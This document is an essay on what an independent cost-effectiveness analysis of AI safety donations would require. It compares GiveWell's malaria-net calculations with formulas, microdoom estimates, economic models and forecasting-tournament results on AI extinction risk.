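# Independent cost-effectiveness analysis of AI safety work: what it requires and why it is hard

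## How GiveWell evaluates charities, and who funds AI safety

Cost-effectiveness analysis compares what an activity costs with the good it does, so that donors can compare different uses of their money. GiveWell, a San Francisco nonprofit that recommends global health programmes, is its best-known practitioner in charity. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld started GiveWell in 2007, according to its entry on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, which aims to do the most good per dollar or hour. GiveWell's researchers estimate what it costs a given charity to save a life in a given place, and they publish their calculations. In the year to January 2026, GiveWell raised $616 million and directed $427 million to programmes in 32 countries, which it expects to save 86,000 lives (GiveWell 2026).

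GiveWell also helped to start Open Philanthropy, which split off in 2017 and took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Coefficient Giving is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, meaning work to keep artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe. It still gives heavily on GiveWell's advice, and raised its allocation to GiveWell's recommendations for the year from $175 million to $1 billion (Coefficient Giving, 2026). Donors can look up what a malaria net achieves, but they have no comparable source for AI safety. Building one would require a counterpart to each step of the malaria calculation.

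### From a malaria net to a life saved

The Against Malaria Foundation (AMF) is one of GiveWell's four top charities. It buys insecticide-treated bed nets, which national malaria programmes hand out in mass campaigns every few years. In August 2025 GiveWell recommended $9.6 million for AMF to get 4.4 million nets to households in Ituri, a province of the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC). GiveWell published the calculation behind this recommendation the following July (GiveWell, 2026).

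GiveWell starts with randomised trials, in which researchers give nets to randomly chosen villages or households and compare them with others that get none. Pryce and colleagues pooled 23 such trials in a 2018 review, and GiveWell summarises each one in a public spreadsheet. GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* (2023) starts from the finding that nets cut malaria cases by 45%. Only five of the trials provide evidence on deaths. In those, deaths from all causes fell by 17%, a result that GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Long-Lasting Insecticide-Treated Nets (LLINs)* (2021) also used. These results do not apply directly to Ituri today, because mosquitoes have grown more resistant to the standard insecticide since the trials and manufacturers have responded with new kinds of net. GiveWell therefore adjusts the effect for each place.

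GiveWell next estimates the cost of reaching a child. GiveWell (2021), on a page last updated in November 2025, puts the average cost of delivering a net at $6 and the cost of reaching one child under five in Ituri at $24. The second figure is higher because some nets go unused and most of the people under the rest are older. In GiveWell's 2023 example for Uganda, a net costs $4.25, 63% of nets are in use, 1.8 people sleep under each, and 17% of the population is under five, so reaching one young child costs about $22.

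For Ituri the chain runs as follows. The ranges are GiveWell's 25th to 75th percentiles.

| Step | Best guess | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | $9.6 million | |
| Cost per child under five reached | $24 | $18–$30 |
| Children reached | 400,000 | |
| Share who would have slept under a net anyway | 24% | 15%–32% |
| Additional children under nets | 300,000 | |
| Years of protection from a net | 1.5 | 1.0–1.9 |
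| Yearly death rate from malaria, under-fives | 1.1% | 0.44%–1.8% |
| Reduction in those deaths from nets | 50% | 40%–60% |
| Child deaths averted | 2,500 | |
| Cost per child death averted, before adjustments | $3,800 | |

Multiplying 300,000 children by 1.5 years, 1.1% and 50% gives the 2,500 deaths averted. But nets also save older people, and children who escape malaria may earn more as adults. To add up these benefits, GiveWell gives each a moral weight, with doubling one person's consumption for one year counted as 1. Averting the death of a child under five from malaria counts as 116, and averting the death of someone older counts as 73. These weights are judgements about value that no trial could supply, and a donor who weighs income against life differently would rank some programmes differently.

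GiveWell uses the weights to compare every programme with one benchmark, based on the extra consumption that cash transfers bring to very poor people. Through preventing child deaths alone, the Ituri grant does 9 times as much good per dollar as the benchmark. Preventing child deaths makes up 63% of the benefits in the model, so the grant does about 14 times as much good per dollar as the benchmark when all benefits are counted.

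GiveWell then adds 53% for benefits and downsides that the main model leaves out, and subtracts 25% for factors particular to the grantee. It also adjusts the model's inputs. Surveys suggested that people in Ituri use their nets less than other Congolese do, and GiveWell cut its estimate of net use by 15% despite doubts about the surveys' timing. GiveWell raised its allowance for misleading monitoring results from 10% to 15%, because insecurity limits in-person checks on where the nets go. The evidence on later income is weaker still, since it comes from two studies of historical campaigns to eradicate malaria, and in 2023 GiveWell discounted it by 70%.

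The last deduction accounts for other funders. If GiveWell pays for something another donor would have funded, its money in effect goes to whatever that donor does instead, which GiveWell calls "funging" (from "fungibility"). In Ituri, the obvious alternative was the Global Fund, a large international funder of malaria programmes, but it had lost American money and was cutting campaigns it had already planned. GiveWell estimated a 5% chance that anyone else would step in, and it takes 4% off the result.

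These adjustments bring the grant to 16 times the benchmark and $3,700 per life saved. That cost is close to the table's $3,800 because counting older people's lives lowers it and the deductions for the grantee and for other funders raise it again.

A charity's average cost per life saved can mislead a donor about what the next gift will do. GiveWell gives a hypothetical example in which the Against Malaria Foundation can spend $1 million in a high-malaria area at $5,000 per life saved, then $2 million in an area with less malaria at $8,000. The average is about $6,700, but a donor who gives after the first $1 million has been raised pays $8,000 per life saved. GiveWell therefore judges separate funding opportunities, usually one programme in one country or region, and asks whether each has room for more funding.

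In May 2026 GiveWell approved AMF's largest grant, $276 million for nets across the DRC, with most of the money coming from Coefficient Giving. The Global Fund caps how much of its malaria money any one country can receive, and without the grant roughly 16 of the country's 26 provinces would have had no net campaign between 2027 and 2029. The grant pays for 92 million nets, but GiveWell counts only about 46 million as additional because the Global Fund would otherwise have bought and delivered some itself. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026) gives an expected 67,000 deaths averted. Dividing the grant by that figure gives about $4,100 per death averted, compared with a published average of $5,500, rounded up to the nearest $500, for AMF grants made from 2022 to 2024.

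All of these figures are less certain than they look. The grant is 6 times as cost-effective as the benchmark if the malaria death rate in Ituri is at the low end of GiveWell's range, and 25 times if it is at the high end. GiveWell's staff set such ranges using their own judgment of how uncertain they are.

### How outsiders can check the work

GiveWell moves money to charities that deliver nets and medicines rather than delivering them itself, and it can stop recommending a charity whose numbers worsen. It posts its cost-effectiveness models as open spreadsheets, so a reader who believes that nets last one year instead of one and a half can change that cell and see how the estimate changes. Its website has a page headed "Our Mistakes". It has also published an outside expert's review of its draft report on nets, including the criticism that the first page defined long-lasting nets wrongly.

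GiveWell also tests its estimates after the fact. Before the $276 million grant, its researchers compared DRC children born in the year after a net campaign with children born just before one. Mortality was 16% lower among the later births, while GiveWell's model implied a fall of at most about 14%. The two figures are close, but the measured fall is imprecise. GiveWell's *Footnotes for “Our Largest Grant To Date”* gives a confidence interval from a fall of 2.8 percentage points to a rise of 0.3. GiveWell then hired an independent researcher to replicate the analysis, according to *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC*. In another review, GiveWell found that a past grant had done twice as much good per dollar as predicted. In GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better Webinar Transcript* (2026), Alex Cohen of GiveWell concluded that estimates at the time of a grant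 are "pretty noisy".

Giving What We Can (2025), which advises donors on where to give, examined one of GiveWell's top-charity evaluations and two smaller grant evaluations. It found the work careful but wanted better justification for the subjective inputs. GiveWell's openness also has limits, since many of the sources for the Ituri grant are unpublished conversations and budgets, and AMF's staff reviewed the page before GiveWell published it.

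### Existential risk and the people who pay to lower it

An existential risk is a chance of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* lists the ways people in the field fear AI could cause such a catastrophe: biological weapons, cyber warfare, attacks on physical and financial infrastructure, manipulation of people, and AI systems that escape human control. Private donors have funded work on these dangers for two decades. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000 to speed up the arrival of advanced AI, but in 2005 it turned to the dangers of AI, with funding from a few donors.

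An AI safety intervention is any funded activity meant to lower catastrophic risk from AI. There are four main kinds. Technical research is work on the AI systems themselves, such as interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. Policy work is meant to change what governments and companies do, such as by campaigning for independent audits of AI developers. Training programmes bring new people into the field, often through fellowships that place them with experienced researchers for a few months. Public communication includes YouTube videos that explain the risks to a general audience.

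Five funders come up repeatedly:

- Coefficient Giving gives away mainly the money of Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.
- Longview Philanthropy advises donors who want to give more than $100,000 a year to AI safety, and runs a pooled Emerging Challenges Fund.
- The Long-Term Future Fund, part of an organisation called EA Funds, collects donations and makes grants to reduce catastrophic risks.
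- The Survival and Flourishing Fund runs grant rounds, largely with the money of Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype.
- Manifund runs a website where projects seek money and donors can fund them in public view.

Giving What We Can last evaluated the Emerging Challenges Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund in 2023, and plans to evaluate both again. But it evaluates funders, so a donor choosing between two AI safety projects needs a different kind of evaluation.

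### "Is there an AI safety GiveWell?"

In September 2025, Michaël Trazzi asked on the EA Forum, in *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, whether anyone published cost-effectiveness analyses of AI safety charities. Trazzi wanted estimates, even rough ones, such as that giving $10 million to a particular organisation would cut the risk of AI causing extinction by 2035 by 0.01% to 0.1%. The closest thing Trazzi knew of was an annual review of AI safety charities by the writer Larks, which had stopped in 2021 and contained no concrete measures of impact.

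Michael Dickens, a researcher who writes about where to donate, wrote that nobody could estimate the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work with anything near GiveWell's rigour. Dickens thought a very rough estimate was possible, but that its author would have to make up the uncertain inputs, readers would disagree about them, and different inputs would radically change the answer. Dickens still thought people should make more of these estimates, and after a correction from other readers, acknowledged that Nuño Sempere had built some models in 2021.

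Austin Chen of Manifund gave further reasons. Feedback is slow, and results depend heavily on background assumptions. Chen compared AI safety to early-stage venture funding, where investors bet on unproven teams with little data to analyse. The field is also small and close-knit, so opinions of projects spread by word of mouth. Few people can do GiveWell-style analysis, and those who can need thick skin to criticise colleagues in print. Large funders have little reason to publish their analyses, because they get their money whether or not they publish, and publishing can cause them trouble.

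Claire Zabel, who worked on AI safety at Open Philanthropy and earlier at GiveWell, argued that estimates of the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work go out of date quickly. A line of research can gain and lose favor within a few years, and an election can ruin the prospects of a group that works with one party. By comparison, one study GiveWell relies on took eight years from start to publication. Zabel also suspected that few small and mid-sized donors would act on the estimates. Comparing AI safety work with GiveWell's charities would also raise hard philosophical questions, such as how to value people who may live in the far future.

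Another commenter expected any single ranking to fail because people disagree deeply about the assumptions, and suggested making estimates that apply only within a stated worldview. A member of Longview's staff replied that Longview does use cost-effectiveness estimates when advising donors, though its method differs somewhat from GiveWell's.

Chen had mentioned that Manifund might soon publish rudimentary results of its own. When a reader asked about them in April 2026, Chen pointed to one analysis, written with Marcus Abramovitch, of the cost-effectiveness of people who make YouTube videos about AI safety. Manifund had no others in preparation.

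## The calculation: from a dollar to a change in existential risk

GiveWell gets from a grant to a number of deaths averted by multiplying a short list of figures. An evaluator of AI safety work could do the same, and the answer would even come out in the same unit:

Lives saved per dollar = (R × f × g × c × L) ÷ C

| Term | Meaning | Where the number would come from |
|---|---|---|
| R, baseline risk | Probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe if nobody works on safety | Forecasts, which run from under 1% to well over 10% |
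| f, removable share | Fraction of that risk that the whole field's work removes | Judgement, since nobody has measured it |
| g, the grant's share | Fraction of the field's work that the grant pays for | A count of research years, adjusted for quality |
| c, counterfactual factor | Fraction of the grant's work that would not have happened anyway | Evidence on what grantees and other funders would have done |
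| L, lives at stake | People whom a catastrophe would kill, or keep from ever being born | World population, plus whatever weight the evaluator gives to future people |
| C, cost | Dollars spent | Accounts |

R and f correspond to the malaria death rate and the effect of nets in the Ituri calculation. The factor c accounts for both the children who would have slept under a net anyway and the donors who might have paid instead.

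Multiplying R, f, g and c gives the change in the probability of catastrophe. People in the field measure this in microdooms, each a one-in-a-million reduction in that probability. A one-in-a-million chance of saving 8 billion people counts as 8,000 expected lives.

### A worked example

Suppose the baseline risk is 10% and the field can remove a tenth of it with a total of 15,000 research years, where a research year is one person's full-time research for a year. That lowers the risk by one percentage point, so each research year averts about 0.67 microdooms and saves 5,333 expected lives. If a research year costs $200,000 and would not have happened without the grant, each expected life saved costs about $38.

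Now suppose the baseline risk is 1% and the field can remove only a hundredth of it.

| | 10% risk, a tenth removable | 1% risk, a hundredth removable |
|---|---|---|
| Risk removed by the whole field | 1 percentage point | 0.01 percentage points |
| Microdooms averted per research year | 0.67 | 0.0067 |
| Expected lives saved per research year | 5,333 | 53 |
| Cost per microdoom | $300,000 | $30 million |
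| Cost per expected life | $38 | $3,750 |

The sceptic's $3,750 is almost exactly what GiveWell expects to pay per life saved in Ituri. The sceptic would therefore see AI safety research and bed nets as roughly equal, while another donor would see the research as a hundred times better. The two agree about salaries, headcounts and arithmetic, and differ only on R and f. Other inputs matter too. If 70% of the research would have happened anyway, the two costs rise to $125 and $12,500, and nets would be the better buy for the sceptic. Comparing costs per life also slightly favours AI safety, because nets mostly save small children, who have more years ahead of them than the average person.

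Dividing the field's effect by 15,000 research years gives an average, but a donor needs to know what the next year of research adds. One approach is to assume that each doubling of the field's total work removes a fixed fraction of the remaining risk. With a 10% risk and 15,000 research years already done, the next research year averts about 0.5 microdooms if a doubling removes 5% of the risk, and about 1 microdoom if it removes 10%. This method requires a guess about the effect of a doubling instead of a guess about f.

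### Two public attempts

One writer on the EA Forum estimated how many microdooms an extra AI safety professional averts over a career, using three models the writer called "extremely naive and simple". All three assume a baseline risk above 20% and a field of about 350 people. If growing the field to 10,000 people cuts the risk by 10 percentage points, and each newcomer contributes equally, a career averts about 10 microdooms. If returns diminish, and a field of ideal size would cut the risk by 20 points, a career averts 49. The third model assumes that the 350 people already cut the risk by 10 points, and that a tenth of them account for 90% of the effect. Under that model, the average person averts 286 microdooms and the median person 31.

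The writer concluded that a career averts at least one microdoom, worth $40 million if saving a life costs $5,000. But the writer assumed the 10 or 20 points at the start, and the models only divide them up. The number of microdooms averted also depends on how long the danger is expected to last. Two people may agree on how much a project lowers this decade's risk, but if one expects the danger to last a hundred times longer, that person will count far fewer microdooms, because most of the total risk lies outside the decade.

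In 2026 a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania, choosing between AI safety and earning money to donate, built a public calculator for the value of a safety career. The student aimed for cautious inputs:

- The baseline risk is 0.75%.
- Each doubling of the field's work removes 5% of the risk.
- The student works for 3.6 years before human-level AI arrives, which comes to 1.7 research years after an adjustment for inexperience.
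- The field's total is about 15,000 research years.
- Only 30% of the work is counterfactual.

By this estimate, the career is worth as much as $13.6 million in donations to GiveWell's charities. To match it, the student would have to donate an average of $5.1 million a year. This figure accounts for the chance that advanced AI either solves global poverty or kills the people the donations had saved.

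At the calculator's $4,000 per life, $13.6 million is equivalent to saving 3,400 lives. The student counted 90 billion lives at stake, so the career averts about 0.04 microdooms, hundreds or thousands of times fewer than in the Forum writer's models. The student and the Forum writer still both value a career in the millions of dollars, partly because the student counted so many more people.

The student had mistakenly attributed the 0.75% baseline risk to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters. A member of the group pointed out that its 2022 estimate was 25%. The student could not say where the lower number came from, and had used Anthropic's Claude to find sources. Because the result is proportional to the baseline risk, using 25% would multiply it by about 33. The student left the article unchanged and now endorses it only as a demonstration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

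Another reader objected that the calculator could not account for harmful work. This reader thought much past safety research had made AI easier to sell and so sped up its development. Such work has a negative f in the formula. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, includes the possibility of harm in its public model. By default, the model gives a small AI safety project a 96.4% chance of having no effect and, if it has an effect, a 30% chance that the effect is harmful.

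### Whose lives count

The student's 90 billion depends on a position in population ethics, the study of how to value lives that might never exist. On one view, only people who are already alive, or who will live whatever we do, have a claim on us, so L is about 8 billion. On the total view, a happy life adds the same value whenever it happens, so L also includes everyone who would have lived later if not for extinction. Some longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, think that 10^36 people could eventually live in the Milky Way. With L that large, almost any reduction in extinction risk does more good than any number of nets.

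The student used a middle estimate of about 90 billion lives at stake. About 3.3 billion people are born in each generation, and the student assumed a 2% chance per generation that something other than AI ends humanity, which gives an expected 165 billion future people. The student halved this to allow for the chance that humanity would recover from an AI catastrophe, then added the 8 billion people now alive. Using 90 billion in the worked example lowers the sceptic's cost per life from $3,750 to $333.

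L could even be negative. *Rethinking the Value of Working on AI Safety* argues that a surviving humanity might spread factory farming through space, and that someone who cares only about reducing suffering could count survival as a loss. Its author recommends spreading effort over several causes and moral views. A commenter replied that this advice works only for people who think AI safety work is at least slightly more likely to help than to harm, and that someone with no idea either way has no reason to support it.

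Population ethics matters a great deal to a donor choosing between AI safety and malaria nets, but much less to one choosing between two AI safety projects, because L multiplies the value of both and cancels out. L does not cancel if only one of the projects is aimed at disasters that would kill many people but leave humanity able to recover, because fewer future lives are at stake in those.

### Economic models of total spending

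Economists have asked how much a whole society should spend on lowering AI risk. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts from the roughly $10 million that US government agencies use as the value of a life. At that price, escaping a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. Jones derives a rule for s, the share of income a society should spend:

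s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, δ is the risk, and V is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. Jones considers values of 0.01, 1% and 180 cautious. They make the right-hand side 1.8%, so a society should spend a little under 2% of its income.

Jones's fuller model assumes a 1% risk over the next ten years and that spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best policy in the baseline is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Giving weight to future people equal in number to the present population raises the share to 29.5%. Across 10 million simulations with inputs drawn from wide ranges, the best share averaged 8.1%, but in a third of the runs the best policy was to spend nothing, because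 the risk was low or the money did little.

These shares are hard to reconcile with Jones's inputs. In the baseline, spending a year's GDP, about $85,000 per person, reduces risk by a quarter of a percentage point. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person, so the spending costs more than living people would gain from it. The mismatch seems to arise because the March 2025 draft measures the value of life in years of consumption but treats ten years of spending as a single unit. With a baseline risk of 10%, the same spending would be worth $250,000 per person, well above its cost. As in the worked example, the result depends on the size of the risk and on how much of it money can remove.

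Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find that even at a 1% risk, a planner acting for everyone would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid it. Their estimate is for eliminating the risk entirely, which no grant can do. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that Jones's models assume a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with ours, would harm people, without examining what incentives it would have.

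Models like these can support spending more on AI safety overall, but a donor can't use them to choose which project to fund, because the economist has to assume how much risk a given sum removes. In Jones's simulations, spending a year's GDP eliminates anywhere from 0 to 99% of the removable risk.

### Reviews that stopped short of a ranking

In *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations* (2021), Nuño Sempere tried to get closer to the choices donors face by reviewing a dozen groups, several of which worked on AI. Sempere had expected to end up with estimates like GiveWell's but "many, many orders of magnitude more uncertain". Even very wide estimates can guide a choice. If one organisation produces between 1 and 1,000,000 units of good for a given amount of resources, and another between 0.01 and 1,000, a donor should pick the first although the ranges overlap.

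Sempere finished without numbers of this kind because each review left factual questions open and Sempere had no common unit for the answers. One possible unit was a count of research projects adjusted for quality, but projects in different fields lead to very different results. Another was the "microtopia", a millionth of the value of an ideal future. A donor could also compare each organisation with the last dollar that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, spends on longtermist work.

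The individual reviews show how hard the factual questions were. Sempere read the testimony that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, had given to Congress, and found it thoughtful, but could not tell whether it had changed any policy. So Sempere relied on Open Philanthropy's grants to the centre, which were $55 million in 2019 and another $8 million in 2021. This is reasonable for an outsider, but it gives donors no independent check on Open Philanthropy's judgement. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which studies how to produce food after a nuclear war, did not answer questions about its budget and staff. Sempere found the AI safety research of the Center on Long-Term Risk hard for an outsider to judge.

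Sempere also warned readers against using the reviews for real decisions, having found two significant mistakes in an earlier review of 24 grants.

### Karnofsky's case against taking the estimates literally

Holden Karnofsky argued in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) that even if an evaluator fills in every term, donors should not act on the result as it stands. He was criticizing, among others, people who held that saving humanity is so valuable that any imaginable chance of success makes extinction-risk charities the best ones to support.

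Before seeing any estimate, a donor has some idea of how much good a typical donation does. Statisticians call this a prior. The estimate is a noisy measurement, and the donor should average it with the prior, giving more weight to whichever is more precise. GiveWell asked Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, to work out the mathematics. When both the prior and the errors follow a bell curve, the adjusted estimate is:

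(m ÷ s² + E ÷ e²) ÷ (1 ÷ s² + 1 ÷ e²)

The prior has mean m and standard deviation s, a measure of its spread. The estimate is E, and its error has standard deviation e.

With a prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, an estimate of 10 is adjusted to 5 if its error also has a standard deviation of 1. If the error has a standard deviation of 10, so that the true value could easily be zero, the adjusted value is about 0.1. When the error's standard deviation always equals the size of the claim, a claim of size X is adjusted to X ÷ (X² + 1), which shrinks as X grows beyond 1. Karnofsky used this to answer "Pascal's mugging", a puzzle in which a stranger demands $10 and threatens a harm so large that even a tiny chance of it seems to justify paying. By this formula, a larger threat deserves less attention.

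The same adjustment applies to the worked example. Karnofsky's method also works on logarithms, so the calculation uses powers of ten. At $38 per life, AI safety research looks about a hundred times as good as nets, or two powers of ten better. Suppose the donor's prior is centred on the research being as good as nets, with a standard deviation of one power of ten, and the estimate's error has a standard deviation of two. The adjusted figure is 0.4 powers of ten, so the research comes out about 2.5 times as good as nets.

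The 2.5 figure is the median. A donor who wants to do the most good on average should use the mean, which a few enormous successes raise to about 21 times nets. But the prior alone, before any estimates, has a mean of about 14 times nets, so most of the 21 comes from the donor's assumption about rare successes.

Critics of the argument concentrated on the prior. David Barry, commenting on GiveWell's post, took a published estimate that treating schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms, saves a life for $100, and assumed that this figure describes a charity in the top 5%. A typical charity then saves a life for about $4,500 if the middle 95% of charities differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, but for about $260 if they differ by a factor of 10. Toby Ord, who founded Giving What We Can, accepted the adjustment but argued that bell curves are the wrong shape for cases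 like the mugger's. Other critics pointed out that a bell-curve prior would have all but ruled out things that have already happened, such as vaccination programmes in poor countries that save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical spending in rich countries.

Karnofsky later told critics that the adjustment does not rule out existential-risk charities. It counts against a charity that relies on the size of the stakes and offers little evidence that it can make a difference. Applying it is hard, because the size of the adjustment depends on how wrong the estimate might be, which the evaluator must also judge.

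### What a rough number is good for

Karnofsky would rather state an intuition openly and let people test it through discussion than use a formula that leaves out most of what a person knows. The main reply is that a formula gives people something specific to discuss.

For example, Sempere's review of ALLFED examined a public model by ALLFED's supporters that gave about 95% confidence that an extra dollar did more good there than in AI safety. Sempere thought several inputs were far too optimistic, changed them, and got about 50%. For the 100-millionth dollar, the changes lowered the model's confidence from about 60% to 15%, though Sempere thought 15% was too low. Despite disagreeing strongly with the inputs, Sempere valued the model because it "gives something to disagree about". Sempere also came to think the case for work on emergency food was more robust than it had seemed, since it held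 up under much more pessimistic inputs.

Similarly, a forecaster spotted the false 0.75% in the student's calculator because the student had written it down with a source. If the student had only called AI safety a good career even for sceptics, nobody could have found the error. The forecaster could also check the figure against Samotsvety's real estimate, which had been published. The student's figure of 5% per doubling comes from a suggestion in an EA Forum comment, and there is no measurement to check it against.

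## Why a reduction in existential risk cannot be observed in time

The student's 5% has no measurement behind it because nobody can observe how far safety work lowers existential risk. People usually explain this by saying that the catastrophe lies in the future. That is only one of four difficulties:

- The outcome comes late, after donors have had to decide.
- It happens once or never, so it has no rate to measure.
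- A change in its probability leaves no trace, even afterwards. If humanity survives the century, nobody can tell whether the risk was 10% or 9%.
- Nobody ever sees the comparison world, in which the donor kept the money.

| Difficulty | Malaria deaths | Nuclear accident | Extinction | Cure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late outcome | No | Partly | Yes | Waiting |
| Once or never | No | Partly | Yes | Many similar cases |
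| No trace of a changed probability | No | Partly | Yes | Many similar cases |
| No comparison world | Yes, but trials supply a substitute | Yes, though before-and-after comparisons help | Yes | Many similar cases, with some left alone at random |

With malaria, the only thing we can't observe is what would have happened without the nets. No one can identify the 2,500 children whom the nets in Ituri should save, because they look the same as children who would have lived anyway. A randomised trial can still measure the nets' effect by comparing groups. If 1.1% of young children without nets die of malaria each year and nets halve that rate, a trial that assigns nets child by child needs about 4,200 children in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Trials that assign nets to whole villages need more.

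Nuclear accidents are much rarer, but the world has more than 400 reactors. *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) counts five accidents that damaged a reactor's core: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and three reactors at Fukushima in 2011. These happened over about 15,000 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year), an average of one accident per 3,000 reactor-years, with a 95% confidence interval from one per 10,000 to one per 1,000. Even this sparse record is enough to refute some claims. If the rate had always been one per 100,000, the chance of no accidents would have been 86%, and the chance of three separate accidents, counting Fukushima as one, would have been about 1 in 2,000.

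Extinction has all four difficulties, and waiting removes only the delay. Suppose humanity reaches 2100 safely. An observer who had thought a 20% risk and a 0.12% risk equally likely would now favour the lower figure by only 56 to 44, because survival was likely under both. The effect of a single programme would be even harder to detect. An observer who thought it equally likely that the programme had cut the risk from 10% to 9% or had done nothing would move from 50% to 50.3%. To detect that cut as reliably as the malaria trial detected its effect, a trial would need about 13,500 worlds in each group, and to detect a cut of one microdoom it would need 1.4 trillion.

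### Asking forecasters instead

Some people are good at predicting one-off events. A US intelligence research agency sponsored a forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015, which showed that tracking people's accuracy can identify individuals who do much better than the rest. The best of them became known as superforecasters. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), however, forecasters can build such a record only on nearer milestones, not on human-level AI itself.

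The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, whose track records come mostly from questions about politics and economics with horizons of two years or less. The other 89 were experts, many of them on particular risks such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Over four stages, participants made forecasts, discussed them in teams and wrote out their reasons, with prizes for good explanations.

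For forecasts about dates after 2030, the institute could not wait for the outcomes, so it used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other participants' forecasts. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had argued for this method because it gives feedback in days instead of decades. If everyone is trying to find the truth, the best way to predict a careful forecaster's answer is to work out the right answer yourself.

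Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, gives the median forecasts for AI:

| Event | Experts on AI | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive, by 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0001% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive, by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% |

The two estimates of extinction by 2100 differ by a factor of eight, and using them as the baseline risk would give costs per life that differ by the same factor. Participants with the best reciprocal scores gave lower figures, 0.24% among the experts and 0.088% among the superforecasters. That would favour the sceptics if reciprocal scores tracked accuracy over decades, but nobody knows whether they do. Superforecasters earned their higher scores by predicting one another, which may only show that they belong to a small community whose members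 talk often.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that four months of argument changed few minds, even among the most active participants. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when events are unlikely to prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

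Some participants gave more ordinary reasons in comments on Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. One had spent 90 minutes on a single early forecast and had forgotten the details by the time feedback came. Another commenter noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts were also not a neutral sample, since about 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

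The estimates also depend on how the question is worded. In a separate survey of the public, people who gave odds instead of percentages put the risk of extinction about a million times lower. An employee of the institute guessed that the wording would matter less to experts and superforecasters.

Despite the gap, both groups gave AI the largest share when the institute asked them to divide an extra $10,000 among existential risks. Like the economists' models, the forecasts help a donor choose between causes but not between AI safety projects, because they cover only R, the baseline risk.

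The Forecasting Research Institute's newer survey has the same limit. In May and June 2026, the institute asked AI experts how likely AI was to kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a median answer of 2% if AI progresses slowly until 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly.

### What the first answers revealed

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. Experts and superforecasters both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing changes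 and the other that current trends continue. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen.

Experts and superforecasters had both expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. In July 2025, an AI system reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an outcome that experts had given an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%. Across four AI benchmarks, including the Olympiad, experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%.

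The experts were less wrong about AI than the superforecasters, so they might also be better guides to AI risk. Both groups think faster progress raises the risk. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters raised their estimate of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1% on the assumption that human-level AI arrives by 2070, and experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The experts' estimate is still six times higher, so agreeing about the pace of AI would not settle the dispute.

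The institute also found that the correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their views of long-run risks were all close to zero. This is a weak test because it used only 38 questions, many of them on energy or weapons, but more questions will resolve in 2030. For now, an evaluator can't use short-run accuracy to choose between the 3% and 0.38% estimates.

### Questions that might change minds by 2030

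After the tournament, the institute looked for near-term events that would bring the two sides' views closer. In April and May 2023 it recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. The "concerned" group consisted of 11 experts referred by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and by other effective altruists. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

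The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the concerned group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to the attention that politicians and the public had begun to give AI risk, not to anything the sceptics had said.

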